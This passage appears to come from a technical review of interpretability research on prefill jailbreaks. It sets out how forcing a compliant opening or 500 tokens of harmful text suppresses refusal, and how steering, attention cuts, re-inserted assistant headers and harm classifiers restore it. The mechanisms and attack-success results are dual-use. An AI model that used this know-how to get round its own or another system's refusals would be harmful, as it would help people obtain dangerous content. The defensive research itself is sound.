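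The problem with this explanation is that $d$ is also a single vector, so adding it moves every state along one line, just as adding the harm direction does. The linear classifier also scores a state by its component along one fitted vector. So the comparison shows that subtracting averages is a poor way to find the best direction, but it doesn't rule out that a single direction could work.

A simpler explanation is that the two vectors are computed from different contrasts at different token positions. The harm direction contrasts harmful with harmless requests at the end of the prompt. The vector $d$ contrasts the model refusing with the model complying on the same requests, at answer positions. It therefore contains whatever keeps a refusal going, and adding it also subtracts the average trace of the prefill. Kwon's other candidate produced almost no refusals. It was computed from refused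 and fulfilled requests under the weaker prefill, and it could not contain that trace because both groups had the same prefill.

The two vectors may still act through the same parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors obtained by three methods in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more.

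Restoring a refusal may not require changing the whole state, either. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) studies jailbreaks that alter the prompt. On average, six to eight patches to early-layer states were enough to make a Llama model refuse. A Gemma 3 model needed about nine, and only from layer 36 onwards. A prefill leaves the prompt unchanged, so it could require quite a different number of patches.

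The transplant's main advantage over the harm direction is that it causes fewer refusals of harmless requests. At 1.5 times normal strength, the harm direction also reached a 74% refusal rate, but with 28% over-refusal. When Kwon added $d$ to prefilled answers to harmless requests, over-refusal rose from 12% to 18%, while the refusal rate for harmful requests in the same run was 75%.

### Restoring a decision or supplying the words

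The transplant may work only by making refusing words more likely. The refusing average comes from a model that is already writing something like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", so it contains information about the words just written and the words about to follow. Adding it to another answer may produce a few refusing words, and the model will usually continue a refusal once it has started. In that case the transplant would show that a refusal can be inserted, which is a weaker result than showing that the model's own decision to refuse can be revived.

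Two of Kwon's other results strengthen this objection. In the first, Kwon measured how far the state at the start of the answer points along the harm direction, and concludes that the measurement mostly reflects the words at that position. Kwon therefore treats it only as an illustration. The value was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with "Sure, here is", which could suggest that the prefill displaced refusal, but the harmless opening "Here's a fun fact:" lowered it further, to −0.82.

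A similar transplant that used only the MLP outputs raised the refusal rate from 3% to 47%, but Kwon warns that such an injection "tests decodability, not active computation". The injected difference contains enough information to produce a refusal, but the model may not compute that difference when it refuses normally. Kwon does not apply this warning to the main transplant, though it fits equally well there. In a narrower intervention, Kwon gave the MLPs the inputs they would have received if the early answer could not attend to the prefill. This lowered the probability of the compliant continuation by 21 percentage points, compared with 7 points in a control, but the gain in refusal probability attributable to the prefill was only 0.26 points.

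Adding $d$ raised over-refusal on harmless requests by only six points, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that $d$ just adds an apology to any answer. Something about the harmful request must help the added vector produce a refusal. That could be a decision to refuse that the prefill had overridden, or just a higher starting probability for refusing words, which the vector then raises enough to produce a refusal.

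### Preventing the answer from reading the prefill

Cutting attention avoids this objection because it adds no refusing state. It also addresses a different question: whether the prefill keeps the answer compliant because later tokens keep attending to it, or whether it sets the first generated token and the answer then stays compliant without further attention to it.

The model computes attention weights by exponentiating scores and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Kwon added $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the score between each early answer position and each prefill token, in every layer and head. This multiplies the weight by $1-\lambda$ before rescaling, so $\lambda=1$ removes it and $\lambda=0.5$ halves it. On average, the prefill received only about 8.2% of the attention from these positions. Removing that share increases every other weight by about 9%, while halving it before rescaling leaves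 the prefill with about 4.3%.

Removing any 8% of attention might disrupt the answer, so the control removed an equal amount from other tokens in the prompt. Kwon had to choose these tokens carefully, since the first token and the template tokens receive far more attention than the prefill. Before the test, Kwon fixed the hypothesis, the comparisons and the result that would count against the hypothesis. The test used 100 harmful requests, and an automated rule also checked each answer for harmful procedural content.

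| Attention removed | Refusal rate | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early answer to prefill | 24% | 18% |
| Early answer to prefill, halved | 3% | 49% |
| Late answer to prefill | 4% | 53% |
| Whole answer to prefill | 29% | 3% |
| Early answer to other prompt tokens, equal amount | 1% | 50% |

The early cut raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 30). The result was nearly the same in Phi-3-mini, where the refusal rate was 1% before the cut, 25% after it and 1% in the control. On harmless requests, refusals rose from 0% to 4%, but that is only one refusal in 24 requests.

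Most answers still did not become refusals, partly because the cut comes too late to affect the first generated token. That token may already commit the model to answering. The prefill also influences later text through the states and words that come after it.

Cutting attention to the prefill only in the late part of the answer had no effect in either model. This doesn't rule out a late refusal, because by then the answer contains several compliant words of its own, and the model can continue from those without reading the prefill. Cutting attention throughout the answer reduced harmful content to 3%, compared with 18% for the early cut alone, which suggests that late attention to the prefill matters once the early attention is gone.

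### The same cut in a base model

The early cut could restore refusal in two ways. The prefill might suppress a safety mechanism, which recovers once the answer tokens can no longer attend to the prefill. Or the model might just be continuing the prefill as it would any text, and the cut weakens that tendency. A model without safety training can help distinguish these explanations because it has no trained refusal mechanism to suppress.

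Kwon therefore made the same cut in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured harmful content, since this model did not refuse. The early cut reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. It stayed at 64% in the control and fell to 61% after the late cut. In the 7B base model, the early cut reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, while it was 66% in the control and 68% after the late cut.

The early cut removed about 61% of the harmful content in the small base model and 65% in its chat version. The answer therefore depends on the prefill even without safety training. Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly through ordinary text continuation. When the cut weakens that continuation, the chat model can fall back on refusing, while the base model writes less harmful text.

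Base models sometimes refuse too, however. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong post, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' rate above 88%. One of the three was an earlier Qwen model, and commenters noted that Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data. If the same is true of Qwen2.5, Kwon's base model may have a weak tendency to refuse that the prefill also overcomes.

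Kwon's measurements suggest that this tendency is small. For each early token, Kwon recorded how much probability the cut took away from the compliant continuation and how much it added to words that begin a refusal. The ratio is

$$c=\frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}.$$

If the compliant token loses 10 percentage points and refusing words gain 2, then $c=0.2$. The ratio was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, an eightfold difference that Kwon attributes to safety training. The gain in refusing words differed less between the models. In the chat model, refusing words gained about 1.3 percentage points and the compliant continuation lost 5.6. In the base model, refusing words gained about half a point and the compliant continuation lost 17.

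Kwon accepts that either explanation could still account for this small remainder. A suppressed safety mechanism might be recovering, or safety training might just have made refusal the most likely alternative when the model stops complying. Both would make refusing words more likely when the prefill loses its influence.

### A weaker result in the 7B chat model

The return to refusal did not replicate clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, where the refusal rate with the prefill was 24% before the early cut and 20% after it. Harmful content fell from 16% to 0%, compared with 23% in the control. Cutting attention to the prefill therefore stopped the harmful text without producing more refusals. Kwon takes this as support for the continuation account and sees refusal as only one of the things a model may write instead of the harmful text.

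In the 7B model, the effect is also less clearly confined to the early part of the answer than Kwon suggests. The late cut reduced harmful content from 16% to 4%, while it made no difference in the smaller models. This drop may be partly noise because there was so little harmful content to start with, but it is a reason not to assume that the early window matters as much in larger models.

### Competition between continuing and refusing

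Experiments on individual attention heads also find a conflict between continuing and refusing. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a phrase that prompts the model to continue and moved it from inside the user's message to just after it, where it works much like a prefill. They then removed individual heads, calling a head a safety head if removing it made harmful answers more common and a continuation head if removing it made them less common.

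In Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack succeeded on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Both kinds of head are evidently active during the attack, and their relative strength affects whether it succeeds.

Kwon, by contrast, removed the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time and found no effect on refusal. The two results are compatible. Kwon used ordinary harmful requests, which the model refuses almost every time, so removing one head may not be enough to change the outcome. Deng and colleagues intervened during an attack, when continuing and refusing were more evenly matched.

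A similar competition appears when a question's format requires a particular kind of answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none when they had to choose a letter from A to D. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing ten heads that promote the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. As in Kwon's experiment, weakening the expected continuation makes refusal more likely, but most of the lost probability goes to other continuations.

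The case for active suppression is strongest in models that reason before answering. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that lower a refusal score just before the final answer begins. In poorly aligned models, removing the 3% of heads with the strongest effect, which they call refusal suppression heads, brought the attack success rate below 10%. But a head that promotes starting a helpful answer would also lower the refusal score, even if it had no specific role in suppressing refusal. Yin and colleagues did not try the same intervention in a base model, which could have helped separate suppression from ordinary continuation. They caution that removing heads can damage other abilities and that the rest of the network may compensate.

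## Restoring the refusal signal 500 tokens into an answer

All of Kwon's interventions fell within the first 22 positions of an answer, and Kwon found that those in the second half of that range had almost no effect. *J-Anchor*, which Running Yang, Beidi Zhao and Xiaoxiao Li published in November 2026, tests a defence much deeper into the answer, where the model starts to write freely after 500 tokens of harmful text. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B goes on to write harmful text for 90.4% of requests without the defence and 0.3% with it.

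This result is the strongest evidence so far that a late intervention can stop a harmful answer. It is weaker evidence that the intervention restored the model's own refusal, because the added signal is much larger than the one the prefill removed and the researchers counted harmful outputs rather than refusals.

### Reading refusal and harm at each token

The researchers measure refusal with the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates which words a state in a middle layer makes the model more likely to write, either at that position or later. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in a function's input changes its output. Here the input is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final-layer state at the same or a later position $t'$:

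$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

The lens averages Jacobians over many prompts and positions, so each layer has a single matrix for all texts. This makes the lens approximate. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that a Jacobian is accurate only near the point where it was computed.

To build a refusal score, the researchers listed words such as "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and "decline", along with Chinese equivalents. The model scores each word $v$ by multiplying the final state by an output vector $w_v$ (leaving aside a rescaling step). A small change $\Delta$ at layer $\ell$ therefore changes the word's score by about $w_v^{\top}J_\ell\Delta$, so the score rises fastest along $J_\ell^{\top}w_v$. The researchers first subtract the vocabulary's average output vector from $w_v$, so that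 the direction raises the refusal word's score relative to the average word's.

This gives one direction per refusal word. The researchers summarise these directions with a few perpendicular axes, enough to account for 90% of their total squared length. A second list of words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "unethical", gives a single harmfulness axis.

The score of a state $h$ on an axis $u$ is

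$$z=\frac{\cos(h,u)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosine on 500 harmless prompts and their answers. A score of 0 is the harmless average, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above it. Positions in the assistant header and positions in the answer have separate averages.

### How the two scores change along a short prefill

The researchers followed both scores in Llama 3.1 8B on 572 harmful requests. Every answer began "Sure! Here are the detailed step-by-step instructions you asked for:", followed by the number 1. The attack succeeded on 383 requests and failed on 189. The average scores at layer 19 were:

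| Score | Attack | Start of prefill | End of prefill | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In the successful attacks, the refusal score lost more than half its value along the prefill, while the harmfulness score lost about a sixth. In the failed attacks, refusal fell less and harmfulness stayed level. The researchers call this pattern refusal-state erosion. They write in their summary that refusal reached the harmless baseline by the end of the prefill, but at this layer the score was still 0.72 standard deviations above the baseline at that point and came close to it only in the generated text.

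A larger drop happens before the prefill starts. In the successful attacks, the harmfulness score averaged 3.80 at the assistant header and fell by 2.25 by the start of the prefill, nine times as much as it fell along the prefill. In the failed attacks, the refusal score fell from 3.55 to 2.16 over the same step. Gradual fading therefore seems to be the smaller part of the decline in both signals, though some of the earlier drop may come from using separate averages for header and answer positions.

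It is also unclear how much the refusal score measures beyond the next few words. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides what the Jacobian lens reads into short-horizon predictions and predictions of a few concepts. A score computed from "sorry" and "cannot" should fall after "Sure! Here are" simply because those words are then unlikely. The high scores in failed attacks have a similar problem, since a model that is writing a refusal will score high on refusal words. So the measurements show that the model moves away from refusing while it still represents something about harm, but they can't show that the fading refusal signal causes the harmful answer.

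These averages also come from a prefill of fewer than 20 tokens. The researchers tested their defence at 500 tokens, but their figures for fading do not extend that far.

### From the header reading to a correction

The defence takes its reference reading at the token in the assistant header that names the assistant's role. The prefill comes after this token, so it cannot affect the reading.

A gate then determines whether the software intervenes. At each of three layers, the software takes the higher of the main refusal score and the harmfulness score at the header, then averages the three results. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model answers normally. For each model, the researchers picked the three layers that best separated harmful from harmless requests in a development set.

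If the gate opens, each refusal axis $i$ gets a target:

$$z_i^{*}=\rho\,\max\big(z_i^{\text{header}},\,z_{\text{harm}}^{\text{header}}\big).$$

The multiplier $\rho$ is 2 for Gemma 4 E4B and 3 for the other three models. The target then stays fixed for the whole answer.

At every token, and at every layer between 40% and 85% of the model's depth (about 15 of Llama's 32 layers), the software compares the current refusal scores with their targets. Where a score is too low, it adds a vector along that axis:

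$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\sum_i \sigma_i\,(z_i^{*}-z_i)\,u_i,$$

with the sum running over the axes that need correcting. In the prefill, these are all the axes below their targets. In text the model writes itself, an axis also has to be below its original header score before a correction starts, but the correction then aims for the full target. A model that has returned to a strongly refusing state therefore receives no further push.

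In an invented example with one refusal axis, suppose the header scores are 3.5 for refusal and 3.8 for harmfulness, and $\rho$ is 3. The target refusal score is $3\times3.8=11.4$. Late in the answer, the refusal score has dropped to 0.7, leaving a gap of 10.7. If $\sigma$ is 0.02 and the state has length 10, the software adds a vector of length $10\times0.02\times10.7=2.14$, about a fifth of the length of the state. Restoring the original score of 3.5 would have taken a vector of length $10\times0.02\times2.8=0.56$. The added vector is nearly four times that long, and the next layer may add another correction.

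The researchers describe the method as restoring refusal, but it also amplifies it, because the target is two or three times the original score. The full method includes the harmfulness score in the target, so an axis gets a high target even if its own refusal score at the header was zero or negative. This pushes some axes well beyond anything the model had computed for the request. In a test on Llama with 500-token prefills, the researchers left harmfulness out, so that each axis's target was three times its own refusal score at the header. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT was then 44.4%, compared with 0.3% for the full method.

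The second variant used one fixed target for every request. Every attack failed on all three benchmarks, but over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, rose from 7.6% to 19.2%. Stopping a harmful answer therefore doesn't require restoring that request's own refusal state. Reading the header mainly helps avoid refusing harmless requests.

### Attack success after 500 tokens

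The researchers made the 500-token prefills with a version of Gemma 3 27B that had been modified to remove its refusals. This version wrote a long, detailed answer to each harmful request, and the researchers used the first 500 tokens as the prefill. The tested model then wrote up to 512 more tokens, and a HarmBench classifier judged only this new text. A late intervention therefore had up to 512 tokens in which to take effect, compared with about ten in Kwon's test.

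The attack success rates on StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests, were:

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 87.5% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 67.7% |
| Random directions | 80.5% | 0.3% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Refusal words without the Jacobian | 79.9% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 13.7% |
| Harmful-minus-harmless direction | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 17.9% |
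| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

Llama's 0.3% rate represents a single request. The method worked least well on Qwen3 8B on this benchmark, though its rates on AdvBench and HarmBench were only 1.0% and 2.5%. A second judge, a DeepSeek model, gave similar results. It rated at least 96% of the undefended answers harmful after 500 tokens, and at most 9.4% of the defended answers for any model and benchmark.

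*J-Anchor* also compares its method with the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. With that training, attacks after 500 tokens still succeeded on 60.1% of StrongREJECT requests for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 6.7% for Qwen3.5 4B. The drop in late refusal that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found in a recovery-trained Gemma model may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

### Why the fixed refusal vector failed

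The fixed vector is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. In three of the four models, it made almost no difference after 500 tokens. The researchers extracted it with the original procedure and added it at one layer, but at half the usual strength, because full strength made the models refuse too many harmless requests. A stronger vector might have stopped more attacks.

Even at half strength, the vector made Llama refuse 60.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 7.6% without steering, and cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84% to 4%. The same vector lowered the attack success rate from 65.2% to 42.8% after the short prefill, but only from 90.4% to 87.5% after 500 tokens. Steering that often causes a refusal before the answer begins can evidently lose nearly all its effect later in the response.

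The way the procedure chooses a vector may contribute to this. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate by its effect on the very first token of the answer. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal, giving a total $P$, and computed

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

For Llama 3, the only such token was "I", as in "I cannot". Among the candidates that met their conditions, the researchers chose the vector whose removal lowered this measure most on harmful requests. Adding the vector only had to bring the average above zero on harmless requests. The procedure therefore selects for the ability to remove refusal from the opening of a response, but not for the ability to start a refusal in the middle of a numbered list.

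Another result suggests that the direction was not the main obstacle. The researchers also computed a direction much as Arditi and colleagues do, by subtracting the average header state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. When they used it with J-Anchor's kind of correction, at many layers and with the size adjusted at each token, the attack success rate for Llama after 500 tokens was 4.5%, compared with 87.5% for Arditi and colleagues' method.

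This comparison favours the second method in one respect, because the researchers chose its strength through a search but ran no comparable search for the fixed vector. They tried eight values, up to 24, and scored each by attack success after short prefills plus over-refusal on XSTest. The search did not include the 500-token attacks, but the chosen strength still worked against them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way a model represents it. The results at 500 tokens fit this, since two directions, one from refusal words and one from harmful and harmless requests, both stopped most attacks. Both used a correction at many layers that grew when the refusal score was low.

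A gate alone does not explain the difference either. Conditional activation steering, an earlier method, also adds a refusal vector only when the request looks harmful. It left Llama's attack success rate at 86.9% after 500 tokens, though the researchers had adapted its settings from other models and used the same steering strength for all four models.

### Correcting only the prefill or only the new text

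The full method starts its corrections at the first prefilled token, so most of them are not late at all. By the time the model writes freely, it has 500 altered states to attend to. To separate the two stages, the researchers also ran the method on the prefill alone and on the generated text alone. The attack success rates on StrongREJECT after 500 tokens were:

| Where corrections apply | Qwen3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
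|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Prefill only | 18.2% | 12.8% |
| Generated text only | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The third row comes closest to a late injection. The model processes 500 tokens of harmful text without any corrections. They start only at the first token it generates, so they can't affect the choice of that token. The attack still fails on more than 90% of requests.

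Correcting only the prefill also works fairly well, even though the steering stops when the model starts to write. As in Kwon's tests, the generated tokens can still attend to the steered prefill. It is not settled which stage matters more. On HarmBench, Llama's rate was 7.5% when the prefill was corrected and 8.2% when the generated text was.

When Kwon left the prefill unsteered, adding the harm direction to the generated tokens almost never produced a refusal. J-Anchor also leaves the prefill unsteered in the third row, where it is 500 tokens long instead of four, but can still stop the answer. Steering the prefill therefore isn't always necessary to stop an answer. Kwon added a fixed amount of a harm direction at one layer, while J-Anchor corrected about half the layers for as long as the score stayed low. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at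 a time at this depth.

### Random directions and broken text

The evidence that a refusal signal stopped the attacks, rather than just any disturbance, comes from steering along random directions. This left the attack success rate at 80.5% for Llama and above 50% for both Qwen models. In Gemma 4 E4B, though, random directions stopped 99.7% of the attacks, almost exactly as many as the refusal axes did, so the Gemma result is no evidence that refusal was involved.

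The random directions are also an imperfect control, because the vectors added along them were probably shorter. The researchers applied the same rule but based the targets on each random direction's own scores at the header, and there is no particular reason to expect those scores to be high on a harmful request. Some of the gap between 80.5% and 0.3% could therefore come from the length of the added vectors. A proper control would add random vectors of the same length.

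The harmful-minus-harmless direction doesn't remove this doubt, because the researchers tuned its strength to stop attacks. The variant without the Jacobian provides slightly better evidence. It used the same refusal words and multiplier, with its own header readings, and 79.9% of the attacks on Llama still succeeded. This result suggests that the correction needs to push along an axis that the later layers turn into refusal words, unless this variant's targets were also much lower.

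A strong push can also lower the attack success rate by wrecking the text. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found directions along which tiny changes cause large, erratic swings in behaviour. In a jailbreak experiment, pushing either way along these directions acted as noise and disrupted the model's behaviour. They did not test Gemma, but something similar could explain why random vectors work so well on it.

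A model that stops writing, repeats itself or drifts off topic counts as defended, just like one that apologises and declines. The HarmBench classifier has instructions not to count vague or very short text as harmful, and the researchers scored empty answers as safe when they used the DeepSeek judge.

A coherent answer can also be neither harmful nor a refusal. After Arditi and colleagues removed Gemma 7B's refusal direction, they asked the model for a tutorial on making a bomb. It listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are ingredients for a bath bomb, and suggested essential oils for fragrance. The response contained no phrase from their refusal list, and their safety classifier did not flag it as harmful. Because such answers occur, they report the two measures separately.

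*J-Anchor* reports attack success for the prefilled requests but not a refusal rate. The researchers used a refusal classifier, WildGuard, on harmless requests, and running it on the attacked answers would have largely settled whether the model returned to refusing. They describe the outcome as a return to refusal, which is plausible because the corrections make words such as "sorry" and "cannot" more likely, and a model that has written a few of them usually goes on to refuse.

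Their own results also give a reason for doubt. When they switched off the gate on Llama, so that every request received corrections, accuracy fell from 81% to 53% on GSM8K and from 55% to 23% on the harder MATH500. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 7.6% to 8.0%. Some of the wrong answers may have been refusals, but damage to the model's reasoning seems a more likely cause of the drop. Harmful requests receive larger corrections than maths problems because their header scores are higher.

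Even if many of the answers turn out to be refusals, the model may not have decided to refuse, because the corrections may just supply the words. The same objection applies to Kwon's transplanted state, but it is stronger here because the researchers built the axes from refusal words. Arditi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by rejecting any candidate from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might act directly on the output words. The corrections here go slightly beyond that limit, to 85% of the model's depth. The harmful-minus-harmless direction is better evidence of whether the model decided to refuse, since it wasn't built from a list of words.

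### Over-refusal and reasoning

With the gate on, the method had little effect on ordinary use in most models. WildGuard gave these over-refusal rates on XSTest and on OKTest, another set of safe prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals:

| Model | XSTest, undefended | XSTest, J-Anchor | OKTest, undefended | OKTest, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 7.6% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
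| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 16.0% | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 11.7% |

Re-inserting the assistant header increased over-refusal in most of the same tests, but the measured rates depend heavily on the judge. On OKTest, WildGuard classified 22.0% of the undefended Llama model's responses as refusals, while the DeepSeek judge classified only 1.0% as refusals. With the DeepSeek judge, Gemma's over-refusal on OKTest rose from 3.0% to 11.7%, a much larger relative increase than with WildGuard.

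No model's accuracy on GSM8K or MATH500, as scored by the DeepSeek judge, changed by more than three percentage points. Each set had 100 problems, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

All of these harmless tests start from an empty answer. The researchers did not prefill half of a harmless answer and check whether the corrections would interrupt it. In practice the gate would usually prevent an interruption, but it classifies the request as harmful or harmless at the header, before the answer begins. The late corrections depend on that early classification, whatever the answer contains.

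The defence depends heavily on the gate opening, as a test with a gradual attack shows. In Crescendo, an attacker leads the model towards a harmful request over up to ten turns of conversation. When the researchers combined Crescendo with a 500-token prefill on Qwen3.5 4B, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 14%. The gate opened in 84 of the 100 conversations, and only one of these ended in a harmful answer. It never opened in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer.

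## Re-inserting the assistant header in the middle of an answer

The correction in *J-Anchor* changes about half of a model's layers at every token. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues get a similar result in *Any-Depth Alignment* without adding any vector. They insert the assistant header again partway through the answer and let the model continue. Inserting it after 500 tokens of harmful text raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 0.4% to 90.8%.

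So the model can still refuse after a long harmful answer. It is less clear whether it can refuse in the middle of one, because a header marks the start of a new turn, which is where models learn to refuse.

### Two ways to use a second header

Both versions of the method check the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. At each check, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far and adds the header to the copy. In Gemma 2, the inserted tokens close the current turn and open a new one for the model. In Llama 2, the header is the marker that normally closes the user's instruction.

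In the first version, called Rethinking, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the new header. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original answer continues unchanged.

In the second version, the model processes the header without generating any text. A logistic regression, like Kwon's harm probe, then classifies the answer using the model's internal state at one header token in a middle layer. If the answer is labeled harmful, the software stops it.

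A check with the classifier takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because the model reuses its earlier computation. A separate guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer. Some harmful text can still reach the user before a check catches it.

### What the header's state shows

To train the classifiers, Zhang and colleagues collected 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful answers. They cut each one to 500 tokens and inserted a header every 25 tokens, which gave about 600,000 training examples and 60,000 for validation. The classifiers were right on more than 99.5% of validation examples in models from several families. Always guessing "harmless" would have been right about 67% of the time.

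The researchers also trained classifiers on the last token of the answer, with no header after it, and these did worse at every layer in every model. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3.1 8B's states, harmful and harmless answers overlapped immediately after the prompt. As the answers grew longer, the two groups separated in the header states but became more mixed in the last-token states. The classifier scores are better evidence than the plot, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full space.

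The choice of inserted token also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token that names the assistant's role often worked best. Other special tokens from the header, and the word "assistant" on its own, were also far more informative than a newline, so a break in the text is not enough.

One plausible explanation is that the state at each position mainly serves to predict the next few words. In the middle of a recipe, those words depend on the recipe and hardly at all on whether the result is dangerous. After a header, the next word may begin either a refusal or an answer, so a judgement about harm helps predict it.

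An experiment on Gemma 2 fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues tracked seven patterns of internal activity associated with refusal. The patterns were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then became strongly active at the inserted header. The researchers show this for a single prompt, and they identified the patterns with a tool trained on the base model, not the chat model.

The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of a jailbroken GPT model rather than harm. That model wrote all the harmful training answers and the harmful prefills in the main tests, while the harmless answers came from other sources. Later tests in *J-Anchor* make this unlikely to be the main reason for the classifier's success. With prefills written by a modified Gemma 3 model, the original Llama 3.1 classifier still reduced attack success on StrongREJECT from 90.4% to 0.3%.

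### Results after 500 and 2,500 tokens

With a 500-token harmful prefill, Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

| Benchmark | No intervention | New header, model continues | New header, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

The first two results columns show refusal rates. The last shows the share of answers that the classifier stopped. The researchers count these as refusals too, although the model itself did not refuse.

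In all the open models, the classifier stayed close to 100% up to 2,500 tokens, the greatest depth tested. Rethinking also remained effective at greater depths, with refusal rates above 95% in most of the better-aligned models.

Anthropic's service does not give outsiders access to Claude Sonnet 4's internal states or template, so the researchers could test only Rethinking on it, and only approximately. After the prefilled answer, they added a second assistant message containing the single word "assistant", since the service did not accept an empty one. This brought the refusal rate above 95% with 500-token prefills on AdvBench. On all four benchmarks, the rate was at least 90% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, whereas without the extra message it fell to between 0% and 15%.

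The researchers assume that the extra message caused the service to insert a new header, but they had no way to check. The word "assistant" may have been enough, as it was for the classifier in Llama 3.1.

*J-Anchor* retests the effect of one late header more directly, inserting it once after 500 harmful tokens and letting the model write the whole continuation from there. Without a defence, attack success on StrongREJECT was above 90% for all four models. With the header, it fell to 6.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.3% for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.0% for Qwen3.5 4B. The header was less effective on Qwen3 8B, whose rate fell to 14.7% on StrongREJECT and only from 81.8% to 32.7% on HarmBench.

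### Models with weak refusal training

Rethinking depends on the model's own tendency to refuse. This is clearest with jailbreak prompts, where the model writes the whole answer itself. Zhang and colleagues checked these answers every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful if no check led to a refusal. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | No intervention | New header, model continues | New header, classifier |
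|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

Re-inserting the assistant header helps less in models that are easier to jailbreak, but the classifier works about as well on them as on other models. For Ministral, the classifier stops 98% of the attacks, while the model refuses only 40% of them when given a new header.

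Ministral's state at the header contains enough information to identify the harmful answers, but the model usually continues them instead of using that information to stop.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals while leaving its representation of harm mostly intact. After Gemma 2 was trained for 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, the classifier still detected more than 99% of answers with 100-token harmful prefills. After the models were fine-tuned on harmful answers, it still detected about 90% in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2.

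Researchers could test whether the model uses the information by removing the classifier's direction from the state at the new header and checking whether refusals stop. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test, so their claim that the method unlocks the model's own alignment rests mainly on Rethinking, where the model writes the refusal itself.

### A late refusal or a new beginning

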